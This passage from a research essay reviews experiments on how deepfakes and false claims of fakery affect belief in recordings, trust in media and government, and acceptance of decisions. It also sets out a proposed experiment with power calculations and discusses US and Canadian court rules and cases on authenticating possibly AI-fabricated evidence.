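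None of these polls measures acceptance. The Illinois Democrat who no longer trusted election results still planned to vote. After the midterms, Van Green (2026) reported in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* that 81% of people who voted for Republican candidates were confident that officials had counted their own vote accurately, compared with the 52% of Republicans in the San Diego poll who trusted the count. Losers may doubt what happened elsewhere but have little complaint about their own polling station, and it is unclear which opinion matters more when they decide whether to accept the result.

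### Verdicts and small effects

Defenders of procedural justice can reasonably reply that the Swedish experiments, like the Finnish one, concern policy choices and are a limited guide to verdicts. Most people who hear about a trial also have no preferred outcome, so they have no loss to resent. Esaiasson and colleagues limit their own conclusion to policy decisions and suggest that fair procedures may still build trust in authorities over time. The reply is weaker for elections, where nearly everyone who follows the count wants a particular result.

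Most of the procedures in these experiments were also respectable ones, such as a referendum or a council vote. In one field experiment the researchers rigged the process by making pupils vote again when the first vote went against the option the researchers favoured. That raised the effect of procedure to 0.14, more than half the effect of the outcome (0.25) and the closest the two came in any of the 27 comparisons. Planting or knowingly using fake evidence is much more like rigging a vote than like choosing experts over a referendum. Experiments that compare one decent procedure with another may therefore provide little evidence of how people react when they believe officials cheated.

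In *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, Magalhães and Abril adapted the Swedish design and got the opposite ranking. Their 939 Portuguese participants imagined a mayor choosing between restoring run-down municipal heritage and making public buildings accessible to disabled people. The scenarios varied whether the mayor let citizens speak at a meeting or decided behind closed doors, consulted independent experts or only allies, and published the documents beforehand or released them afterwards on request. In all three cases, fair procedure had a larger effect than getting the preferred outcome on satisfaction with the mayor's office and willingness to vote for the mayor. For the public meeting, the effects on satisfaction were 0.42 for fair procedure and 0.20 for the preferred outcome, in standardised units that are not comparable with the Swedish figures.

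The two teams asked different questions, which probably explains much of the disagreement. People can think worse of a mayor who shuts them out and still accept the ramps, or think well of the mayor and still resent losing the restoration. Both projects were worthwhile, so participants lost little if their side was not chosen. The researchers recruited them through social networks and elsewhere online, so they may not represent the Portuguese public. The result is mildly encouraging for courts and election authorities because it suggests that fair procedure can protect an institution's standing even when it does not make a particular loss easier to accept.

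A small effect on losers could also matter. Suppose willingness to accept a result follows a bell curve on the losing side, and only the 2.3% of people more than two standard deviations below the average refuse. A reform that raises everybody's willingness by a tenth of a standard deviation would reduce that share to 1.8%. On a losing side of 70 million voters, about 340,000 fewer people would refuse. The estimated effect of a referendum in the begging experiment was close to a tenth of a standard deviation, though the true effect could easily be zero.

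That calculation assumes that a reform affects the angriest losers as much as everyone else. Experiments by Ståhl and colleagues suggest otherwise, since a chance to speak had no significant effect on people who expected the authority to be biased. If the losers most likely to reject a decision are also the most convinced that the system is against them, fairer procedures will mainly please losers who would have accepted the result anyway.

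### After the next change of president

If people's confidence in elections depends on whether their party wins, a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election should raise Democrats' confidence and lower Republicans' again, even though voters will have heard far more about deepfakes by then. Willingness to accept the result should follow the same pattern. In court cases, news about fabricated evidence should have little effect on people with no stake in the verdict, and people with a stake should judge the verdict by whether their side won.

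A researcher could test this view by randomly assigning some people to read an article about convincing deepfakes, then randomly telling each person that their side had won or lost a dispute decided on the evidence of a recording. People who hold the view expect the outcome to have a large effect on acceptance and the article hardly any. They would be wrong if the article made winners less willing to accept the decision or made losers much less willing.

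## Does doubt about recordings turn into distrust of institutions?

Researchers have run parts of that test by warning people about deepfakes, showing them fakes, or presenting a politician who falsely calls a genuine video fake. Most of the experiments then asked whether people believed the recording. Some also asked about trust in the news media, and a few about trust in government. In these experiments, doubt has mostly not spread far beyond the recording that prompted it.

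### Belief in one recording

In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published an early experiment in which 2,005 British adults watched a deepfake of Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, crudely insulting Donald Trump. Some participants saw only the fake Obama, in a clip of 4 or 26 seconds. Others saw the full video, in which Peele reveals the trick and warns about deepfakes. When asked whether Obama had ever used the insult, 15% to 17% of each group said yes, but 35% and 37% said they did not know after the short clips, compared with 28% after the full video. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, cite the experiment as evidence that deepfakes leave viewers uncertain. Because the video was fake, the experiment did not show whether people would also doubt genuine ones.

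Ternovski and colleagues tested the effect of warnings about deepfakes in two American experiments in 2020. In one, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician promise to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording, so it made people more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart.

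The other experiment used genuine footage from 2002 of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants knew Romney's party, so the promise might have surprised them. The same warning raised the rating by 0.26 points and the share who agreed that the video was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also lowered the share who said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

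These effects on genuine videos, about 0.5 and 0.2 standard deviations, may be larger than a news story about deepfakes would produce. The warning appeared directly above the video, and a viewer could reasonably take it as a hint that something was wrong with that clip. People usually read such stories days or months before they see a recording that matters. But they may read many of them, and almost a quarter of the unwarned viewers already thought the genuine Romney video was a deepfake.

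Some ways of teaching people about fakes work better than a bare warning. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five short lessons, including written tips, a game, and practice with feedback, on 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved people's ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points, and people trusted real images as much as before. Chesney and Citron predicted that warnings would mostly produce general doubt. Their prediction describes the bare warning in the 2020 experiments well, but it is too pessimistic about good training. Lessons that teach people to look for visible flaws will become less useful as image generators stop making those flaws.

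### False denials

A warning about deepfakes is neutral, but a politician caught on video has an obvious reason to call the video fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) was the first experimental test of whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as fake. The researchers ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. One version emphasized how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

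Against written reports, the lie raised support for the politician, compared with silence, by 0.17 standard deviations when it emphasized uncertainty and by 0.21 when it blamed opponents. In the February 2021 experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

Politicians who falsely called a real scandal misinformation mostly failed to gain support when the scandal was shown on video. Schiff and colleagues made four comparisons with video and found a reliable gain in only one, of 0.14 standard deviations. In that comparison, from November 2022, just after the midterm elections, the politician blamed opponents.

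The lies also changed what people believed, at least when the question was clear. In the last experiment, 44% of people who read the written story and heard nothing from the politician believed the politician had made the remarks, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a lie, depending on the version. Earlier experiments asked more vaguely whether people believed "the story" and found no reliable change in belief, even where support for the politician rose. Some people may therefore have gone back to supporting the politician without deciding that the report was false.

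Party loyalty does not account for these results. When Schiff and colleagues had politicians blame their opponents for a written story, support rose by 0.17 standard deviations among voters of the other party, compared with 0.28 among the politician's own. Voters of the other party still mostly opposed the politician, but less strongly. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two survey experiments from autumn 2020, with 5,724 respondents, in which people were more likely to doubt a scandal that reflected badly on their own party, whatever the evidence. That finding does fit the view that people accept what suits their side.

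Politicians who lie about a report may gain little more by calling it fake than by simply denying it. In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues compared claims of misinformation, plain denials and apologies as responses to written reports. Compared with apologies, claims of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations and plain denials by about 0.05. The difference between those two effects could easily be due to chance.

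### A liar's dividend for video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a different result with video. In early 2024 they showed a German sample of 182 people, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

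On a seven-point scale, participants rated the politician's leadership ability 1.22 points higher after the deepfake claim than after the apology, a difference of about one standard deviation. They also leaned 0.94 points further towards thinking that someone had manipulated the video. Even after reading one politician's admission, participants rated that video 4.09 on average, where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated.

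The comparison with an apology probably explains much of the disagreement between the two teams. A politician who apologises for speaking drunk in parliament admits to being unfit for work that day, and people may rate that politician's leadership lower for the admission itself. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only 0.20 of the 1.22 points, about a sixth, arose because people thought the video was fake. Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence in their video experiments. The German experiment had no silent group, so nobody can tell how much the lie raised doubt about the video and how much the apology lowered it.

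The recordings also differed. Schiff and colleagues used clips of politicians making particular remarks, while the German participants had to judge whether someone sounded drunk. A forger can make a sober person sound drunk by slowing a recording down, so the deepfake claim was easier to believe. Grohmann and colleagues point out that people found half of the videos in the American experiments somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have come across before. German participants had probably never heard of either politician. They also had no party loyalty to defend, which, if anything, should have made them less willing to believe the lie.

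Timing is a more worrying explanation. In February 2021, 22% of participants in the American video experiment had never heard of software that makes fake videos. In the November 2022 experiment, that share was 8%, and lying about a video helped the liar. If people believe denials more readily as they learn about deepfakes, as Chesney and Citron predicted, a gain should have appeared in 2024 even with a silent comparison group. Schiff and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the change between the two experiments, including a heated election season and a different supplier of participants.

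A sample of 182, mostly students, is too small to overturn experiments with thousands of adults. But the reassuring finding about video dates from 2021 and 2022, before most people could make a convincing fake themselves, so relying on it now would be unwise. Repeating the American video experiments with current clips and a silent comparison group would be a cheap way to test whether it still holds.

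In their 2021 experiment with a fact-check, Schiff and colleagues followed the politician's lie with a statement rejecting it, and the politician's gain disappeared. That gain was small, though (0.08 standard deviations), and the story was written rather than filmed. A court does something similar when it explains why it thinks a recording is genuine. Corrections did less for confidence in elections in the experiment by Berlinski and colleagues, but there the false claims came from leaders whom many participants already trusted.

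### Trust in the news media

A person could decide that one video is fake and still trust the news as much as before. Schiff and colleagues expected false claims of misinformation to lower trust in the media generally, and they asked about that trust in every experiment. In four experiments with written stories, claims that emphasized uncertainty changed trust by −0.05, −0.08, +0.02 and −0.03 standard deviations compared with silence. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. Weighting the four results by their precision gives an average fall of 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 0.01. One false claim therefore does not cause a large fall in trust, but it may cause a small one.

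The same claims did leave trust 0.12 standard deviations lower than an apology. Apologies may have raised trust, because a politician who admits to a scandal confirms that the journalists got it right. A guilty plea in court similarly confirms the prosecution's evidence in a way that a contested verdict cannot.

Grohmann and colleagues also found no reliable difference in media trust between the two groups, but with 182 people they could have missed a fall of as much as 0.4 standard deviations. People who thought the video was fake did trust the media less, with a correlation of −0.20. Doubt about the video may have lowered their trust, or people who already distrusted the media may have been quicker to suspect the video.

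Vaccari and Chadwick reported that the deceptive clips lowered trust in news on social media by making people uncertain, but this finding has the same weakness. They randomly assigned the clips but not the uncertainty, and people who said they did not know whether Obama had used the insult may have differed from the rest in other ways. The estimated effect through uncertainty was −0.015 points on a four-point scale, and the clips' remaining effect was +0.005. The total was a fall of 0.01 points, which is practically nothing.

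Even if the German correlation were entirely causal, the effect on trust would be small. A warning that raises doubt about a genuine video by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, as in the experiments by Ternovski and colleagues, would lower media trust by a fifth as much, or 0.04 to 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small reliably requires a very large sample, which one team has had.

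### Less trust and more visits

For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) worked with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, 94% of them subscribers, took one of two quizzes. The AI quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which had been generated with AI. The comparison quiz showed similar pictures, all real, and asked which countries they came from. Readers answered 28% of the questions correctly on average in the AI quiz and 88% in the comparison quiz.

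The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered overall trust in news by 0.1. Trust fell in every outlet the researchers asked about, including public television, TikTok and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. These drops were tiny in absolute terms. For example, readers' trust in the paper fell by about 0.02 points from an average of 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Yet in the three days after the quiz, people who had taken the AI version visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often than those who had taken the other version, which is roughly one extra visit every nine days. The difference shrank over the next few weeks until the researchers could no longer detect it. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, the newspaper had kept about one percentage point more of the subscribers who took the AI quiz than of those who took the other,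 which amounts to about a third fewer cancellations.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which readers prefer sources with less error. AI fakes add error to every source, but a careful newspaper can filter some of it out. Its reports still become less reliable, so trusting it slightly less is reasonable. But the alternatives get worse faster, so the newspaper becomes more valuable by comparison.

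The table gives an example with invented numbers. A reader combines a newspaper with social media, weighting each in proportion to its accuracy. The error figures are variances, which measure how widely reports scatter around the truth. Fakes add 2 to the error of social media.

| Situation | Newspaper's error | Social media's error | Weight on the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fakes | 1 | 2 | 67% |
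| After fakes, if the paper filters out three-quarters of the added error | 1.5 | 4 | 73% |
| After fakes, if the paper filters out half of it | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| After fakes, if the paper filters out none of it | 3 | 4 | 57% |

The newspaper gains in this example only if it filters out more than half of the added error. A court or an election office could gain in the same way if it catches far more fakes than the sources people would otherwise rely on, and if people know that it does. Heaton and colleagues worry that litigants will come to believe a fake can win, which would place courts in the bottom row.

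The comparison with courts has limits, however. A reader who is losing confidence in a newspaper can cancel, so keeping the subscription is some evidence of trust. But a defendant has to attend court, and a voter whose candidate loses has to live under the winner, whether or not they trust the institution. People could also resent a court's rulings even as they turn to it more often because they need somebody to settle what is true.

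The readers in this experiment also already trusted the newspaper almost completely. The extra visits came from heavy readers, and light readers' visits did not change. Doubt seems to make people return to a source they already rely on. For a voter who distrusts election officials, that source may be a party leader or favourite commentator who says the count was crooked, and learning about deepfakes could then make the voter rely on that person more.

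A survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any of the outlets. The effect on attitudes evidently fades within a year of a single lesson in how convincing fakes have become, although people who get such lessons constantly might react differently.

### Trust in government

*False failures, real distrust* (Ahmed, Masood and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the pessimists' worry about public institutions. In June 2023, the researchers randomly showed some of 303 Americans and 310 Singaporeans an AI-generated image of a bridge collapse that never happened, presented as a social media post. The bridge was said to be in Detroit for the Americans and in the west of the island for the Singaporeans. The other participants saw no post. All participants then rated their agreement with the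 statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 to 5.

Average distrust was 3.48 among Americans who saw the image and 3.19 among those who did not, an increase of 0.24 standard deviations. Singaporeans showed no effect, with averages of 2.46 and 2.51. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that Americans are more easily moved because their politics and news media are polarised, whereas Singapore's media are closer to the state and its citizens trust the government more. The effects in the two countries differ by 0.34 points, with a standard error of about 0.2, so the difference could be due to chance. The American effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

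Among Americans who had seen the image, those with more education expressed less distrust, but education made no significant difference among those who had not seen it. Participants' scores on a short test of careful reasoning did not affect the result in either country. The education result is suggestive at most, because it was borderline significant and education was one of several traits the researchers examined.

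The experiment tested whether people believe a fake that makes the government look bad, not whether they doubt genuine evidence. General doubt might even have protected the government, as in the earlier example of a fake video of FBI agents. The comparison group also saw no picture, so the effect may have come from thinking about collapsing bridges rather than from anything specific to AI. A genuine photograph of a collapse, or a written rumour about one, might have had the same effect.

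### Acceptance of a decision

Two searches found no experiment that varied people's doubt about recordings and then measured whether they accepted a decision, although one may exist. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Trust in Evidence in an Era of Deepfakes* describes the nearest work, a project that uses a recorded mock trial to study how people acting as jurors talk about footage that might be fake. The project studies jurors, who make the decision, rather than the people affected by it, whose acceptance is at issue here.

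The table sets out the measured effects in standard deviations, starting with the questions closest to the recording.

| What researchers measured | Experiment | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that a genuine video is fake, after a warning | Ternovski and colleagues, 2020 | +0.5 and +0.2 |
| Belief that a genuine video is fake, after a false denial instead of an apology | Grohmann and colleagues, 2024 | about +0.7 |
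| Belief in a true written story, after a false denial | Schiff and colleagues, November 2022 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| Trust in the media, after a false denial that dwelt on uncertainty | Schiff and colleagues, 2021–2022 | −0.03, possibly zero |
| Trust in news, after a quiz on AI images | Campante and colleagues, 2025 | −0.1 |
| Distrust of government, after seeing a fake bridge collapse | Ahmed and colleagues, 2023 | +0.24 in the US, none in Singapore |
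| Acceptance of a decision | None found | Unknown |

Except in the bridge experiment, which deceived people rather than making them doubtful, the effects shrink as the questions move from the recording to the institution. This is expected if some people drop out at each step between doubting a recording and rejecting a decision. The effect on acceptance of a decision is therefore probably smaller than 0.1 standard deviations for most people. It could be much larger for people who have just lost, because doubt gives them a reason to reject the decision, but no experiment in the table tested such people.

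### An experiment on people who lost

The missing experiment would give every participant an unfavorable decision and vary two things at random. Half would first get a reminder that fakes are common. Independently, half would see a strong procedure used to reach the decision and the rest a weak one, making four groups.

Real stakes matter in an experiment on this question, because Esaiasson and colleagues found that people resent imagined losses more than actual ones. Each participant could join a team that does a paid online task. Another team would then accuse one of the participant's team-mates of cheating, with a short screen recording as the main evidence. An adjudicator would rule against the participant's team, which would lose its bonus. The participant would not have seen the alleged cheating and would have to rely on the recording, much as a citizen does with a trial or an election.

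The quiz from *Süddeutsche Zeitung* would make a good reminder because it has been shown to raise concern, and the other half would take the quiz about countries. The reminder should come well before the dispute. If it appeared next to the recording, as Ternovski and colleagues' warning did, it would look like a comment on that recording.

The strong procedure would be the open, even-handed hearing already suggested for testing the procedural view, and the weak one would be an announcement of the result with no hearing. The strong version must not include extra evidence, such as a second recording. Otherwise a researcher could not tell whether people accepted the ruling because the process was fair or because the evidence was stronger.

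Afterwards, participants would say how likely they think the recording is to be genuine, how much they trust the adjudicator, and whether they accept the ruling. The researchers should also measure acceptance by what participants do. They could ask each participant to release the disputed bonus to the other team once any appeal is over, and count how many refuse.

Suppose the results looked like the following invented ones.

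| Share who release the bonus | No reminder | Reminder of fakes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak procedure | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Strong procedure | 82% | 80% | 2 points |

The reminder lowers acceptance by 6 percentage points under the weak procedure and by 2 under the strong one. The 4-point difference is the interaction, which measures how much a strong procedure protects acceptance from doubt about evidence. When about 80% of people accept, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.4, so 4 points is 0.1 standard deviations.

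An effect that small is still worth finding because, as calculated earlier, it could mean hundreds of thousands fewer refusals in a large election. Detecting it takes a large experiment.

Let n be the number of people in each of the four groups, and measure acceptance in standard deviations. The average of one group has a variance of 1/n. The interaction adds and subtracts four such averages, so its variance is 4/n and its standard error is 2/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect with the usual 5% test, the effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For an interaction of 0.1, this gives:

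0.1 = 2.80 × 2/√n

√n = 5.6/0.1 = 56

n = 56² = 3,136

That is about 3,100 people in each group, or about 12,500 in all. An experiment as large as the one by Grohmann and colleagues could detect only interactions of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Even the largest of the five experiments by Schiff and colleagues, with 4,432 people, could have detected only interactions of about 0.17 standard deviations or more.

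The reminder's overall effect, averaged over the two procedures, is easier to detect. Half of the sample would be on each side of the comparison, so the standard error would be 2/√n, and 12,500 people would be enough to detect a fall of 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting whether a reminder of fakes lowers acceptance by 0.1 would take about 3,100 people. Testing whether fair procedure reduces that effect takes four times as many.

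The researchers could reduce the number of participants needed by asking them beforehand about their trust in authorities and their willingness to accept adverse rulings, then adjusting for differences unrelated to the experiment. If those answers explained a quarter of the variation in acceptance, the total would fall by a quarter, to about 9,400. If a fifth of participants ignored the quiz or the ruling, however, an interaction of 0.1 would shrink to 0.08 on average, and the total needed would rise to about 19,600.

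Adding winners would help test for honest discounting. Including as many winners as losers would double the sample, so a cheaper option is to add a smaller group of winners and ask them only about the recording and the adjudicator. Either way, the researchers should tell all participants afterwards that they staged the dispute, and pay everyone the bonus.

The researchers should also question participants again some weeks later. Resentment at a lost bonus may fade over those weeks, and so may memory of the quiz. If only the resentment fades, people who had the reminder might still call the recording fake after accepting the loss. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, used a follow-up like this to study the effects of calling an authentic political speech misinformation or a deepfake, with 788 people in the second wave.

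## Court verdicts when any recording can be called fake

American federal judges have so far seen few claims that a recording was a deepfake. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed trial and bankruptcy judges for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel that proposes changes to the federal rules of evidence. Several judges had wanted to know more about the problem before proposing a new rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*. Of the 931 judges who replied to the survey, 15 said that a party had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake. Ten reported one challenge, one reported two, and four reported three or four, for a total of 24 to 28 challenges in 2024 and 2025.

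### Fakes that nobody challenges

These figures leave out undetected fakes and include challenges to genuine recordings, so they don't reliably show how many fakes reach court. The survey also left out state judges, who hear the great majority of American cases, including *Amyda* and *Mendones*. And 55% of the federal judges surveyed did not reply. If they had seen challenges at the same rate as those who did, the total would be about 33 judges rather than 15, but judges who had dealt with a deepfake may have been more likely to reply.

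Some disputes also leave no ruling, so a search for rulings on deepfakes would miss them. In one of the most serious cases in the survey, reported by a judge, an informant gave federal prosecutors false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The prosecutors later dropped the case without explaining why, and the file contains no decision about the evidence. The details came out in open court in January 2026, when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. But the count is too high in other ways, since one of the four cases the researchers could trace concerned a zoomed-in clip of genuine footage.

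The researchers also asked whether judges would want some initial showing from the challenger before looking into a claim. Among judges who had never met a challenge, 82% said they would. Of 17 judges who answered the same question about challenges they had met, only 8 had required a showing. That gap is too large to be chance. A judge facing a real objection may find it easier to look into it than to rule on whether it deserves a look.

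Most judges would require little from someone challenging the authenticity of evidence. Of the 679 who described what they would require, 42% wanted some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and 35% would accept a reason for suspicion that went beyond speculation. Only 3% would insist on expert evidence, so most challengers could meet the requirement without paying for an expert. Judges who had never faced a challenge were more likely to want new rules on authenticity (55%) than those who had (5 of 15), but the second group is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

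### The threshold in Rule 901

To authenticate an item under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party says it is. The judge admits the item if a reasonable jury could conclude that it is probably genuine. The jury, not the judge, then decides whether it is genuine and how far to believe it. Furman (2026), the committee's chair, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

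Rule 901(b) lists examples of evidence that is enough to authenticate an item. Someone who knows the item can identify it, someone who knows a voice can recognise it, and distinctive features can suffice when the circumstances support them. Under Iowa's version, the prosecution in *Amyda* could rely on the bedroom, the clothing and the tattoo. The defence also invoked the best-evidence rule, under which a copy is as good as the original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity. As Brown explains, the justices held that speculation about AI did not raise such a question.

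The low threshold worked well when forging a recording took skill and most recordings were genuine. Now, however, a well-supported objection hardly affects whether the jury sees the item. Suppose an expert finds signs of manipulation in an audio file, but a friend of the speaker swears the voice is the speaker's. A reasonable jury could believe the friend, so the judge admits the file. Something similar happened in *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal case in Virginia about a settlement. The defendant called a recorded phone call a deepfake, and after a hearing the judge accepted the recording because a witness knew the defendant's voice. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, objects that a good voice clone can deceive people who know the speaker.

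### Draft Rule 901(c)

The committee has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), for claims that generative AI fabricated an item of evidence in whole or in part. The challenger must first present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. Pointing out that deepfakes are common or easy to make is not enough. The challenger must also give reasonable notice before trial, unless the judge excuses it, so that the other side can prepare to respond.

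If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. This is a higher standard, and the judge now decides the question instead of asking what a reasonable jury might think. The examples in Rule 901(b) are no longer sufficient by themselves. According to the draft's explanatory note, testimony from a witness who knows the item will not ordinarily be enough, since that witness may sincerely mistake a fake for the real thing.

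Suppose a judge has heard both sides and thinks there is a 40% chance that a video is genuine, although a reasonable jury could put the chance above 50%. The jury would see the video under the present rule but not under the draft. If the judge's estimate were 60%, the jury would see it under either rule. So once a challenger has met the first requirement, the draft changes the result only for recordings that the judge thinks are probably fake but a reasonable jury could find genuine. If judges' estimates are right on average, then out of 100 recordings they put at 40%, the draft would keep out 60 fakes and 40 genuine recordings. That is an improvement if juries would have believed most of the fakes, but not if they would have spotted them.

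Capra's memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules discusses an essay by Edward Cheng, a law professor who thinks courts need no new rule. Like Diamantis and colleagues, Cheng expects jurors to give recordings less weight as fakes become common. Capra replies that jurors would be fooled for a long time before they adjusted. He adds that they would then discount genuine recordings as much as fakes, and he sees no reason for courts to stop trying to tell the two apart.

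### One recording under both rules

An employee might secretly film a manager harassing her when nobody else is present. If she sues, the video will be most of her evidence, and the manager may call it a deepfake.

Under Rule 901, the witness testifies that she filmed the video on her phone and that it shows the manager's office, which is enough for the jury to see it. The manager's lawyer can cross-examine her and, if the judge allows it, suggest that anyone could have faked such a video. If the manager also has an expert who thinks the lips do not match the words, the jury weighs the expert's testimony against hers.

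Under the draft rule, a bare denial would not lead to an inquiry. The explanatory note adds that judges can already stop lawyers from telling juries, without any basis, that no recording can be trusted. It cites a 2021 decision in which a federal judge in New York threw out a verdict because a lawyer had baselessly called the other side's videos "manufactured". But with an expert report, the manager would probably get a hearing, and the employee would have to convince the judge. She could produce the phone, with the original file among her other pictures from that week, or a colleague she told the next morning. If she has lost the phone and told nobody, the judge may well exclude the video even if it is genuine.

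| The manager has | The employee has | Rule 901 | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a denial | Her testimony | Jury sees the video | Jury sees the video |
| An expert report | Her testimony | Jury sees the video and hears the expert | Judge may well exclude the video |
| An expert report | Her testimony, the phone and a colleague | Jury sees the video and hears the expert | Judge probably admits the video, and the jury still hears the expert |

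The draft might make the losing side more willing to accept the result in the bottom row, since the judge would have properly heard and answered the manager's objection. The middle row is more troublesome. If the employee has posted the video online, the public will have seen evidence that the jury never saw, and they may think a verdict for the manager is wrong even though the judge had sensible reasons for excluding it.

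### A rule in reserve

In May 2026 the committee decided not to amend Rule 901 for now. Furman reports that there are few examples of courts having to deal with deepfakes, and that the committee wants to perfect a draft it can use without delay if the need arises. Capra had pointed out that even a rule approved for public comment that month could not take effect before December 2028. On the same timetable, a rule approved in spring 2027 could not take effect before December 2029. The committee also put off draft Rule 707, which would hold AI output offered without an expert witness to the reliability standards for expert testimony.

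The committee scheduled its next meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston (PRIA, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*, 2026) and planned a symposium there on whether either rule was necessary (LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). Neither rule is in force, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Judges must therefore handle claims that a recording is fake under the existing rules, which they do not all apply in the same way.

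### Two courts and two bedrooms

In February 2026, New York's highest court decided *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case, by four votes to three and reached almost the opposite conclusion from Iowa's. The videos appeared to show an adult having sex with a child, and the furniture in them matched the home. The majority held that the matching furniture did not authenticate the videos, because people who fabricate videos typically start from real images of real places. It also noted that someone who had held the files was technically skilled.

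Judge Singas, dissenting, thought the majority relied on surmise alone. She warned that anyone could now force the other side to hire a video expert by alleging a deepfake, and she considered draft Rule 901(c) a better approach. Judge Troutman, also dissenting, asked how a party could answer such a claim if matching details no longer counted.

Matching details are much weaker evidence if a possible forger had access to them. The defence in *Amyda* did not identify such a person, but in *M.S.* the person with the skills also had the files. The New York result may therefore be defensible on its facts, but the majority's reasoning casts suspicion on matching details in every case. That would most harm victims who have nothing else to support a recording.

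Other judges have examined weak claims carefully. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a Las Vegas casino after a fight with its security guards said somebody had inserted speech into the footage, and he pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the video. A police systems administrator swore that the department could not add anything to its recordings. The casino supplied a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage and found no sign of alteration. Capra thinks this was a lot of effort for a claim with so little support. But the plaintiff, though he lost, got an answer to his specific point. Courts can manage two dozen such inquiries in two years, but they could not manage one for every case with a video if lawyers always raised the objection.

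In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), by contrast, a defendant who said that the government had fabricated wiretap recordings asked to inspect the equipment. The judge refused but let him make the argument to the jury. Capra calls this "less than ideal", and it seems unlikely to satisfy anyone, since the defendant gets no check of the recordings and the jury may hear an unsupported accusation. The defence in *Amyda* also told the jury, without evidence, that the video might be fake, and the jury convicted anyway.

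Such claims can also appear long after a verdict. In *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia* (2026), a convicted man alleged that the police had used AI to alter body-camera footage of his arrest. The judge found that some of his claims were too late and that he should have brought others in a different kind of proceeding, so the ruling did not settle whether the footage was genuine. His lawsuit is an example of someone refusing to accept a verdict on the ground that AI was used to alter the evidence, but the case of one man with an obvious stake in the matter is not evidence of what the wider public believes.

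### Canada and The Hague

In *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, Lee (2026) summarises for defendants the Council's recent guidance to Canadian judges. The guidance is not binding and creates no new law. The Council warns judges about fabricated evidence and also about the deepfake defence, in which a party claims that a genuine recording is an AI fake. Under the guidance, judges should not accept such a claim merely because the technology exists, or dismiss it without consideration. They should decide it on the rest of the evidence.

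The council refers to two Ontario decisions from 2025, *R. v. Medow* and *R. v. Cheng*. In *Medow*, the judge accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage. That is close to the Iowa approach. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian lawyers expect to see more deepfake evidence in court and more accusations that real evidence is fake.

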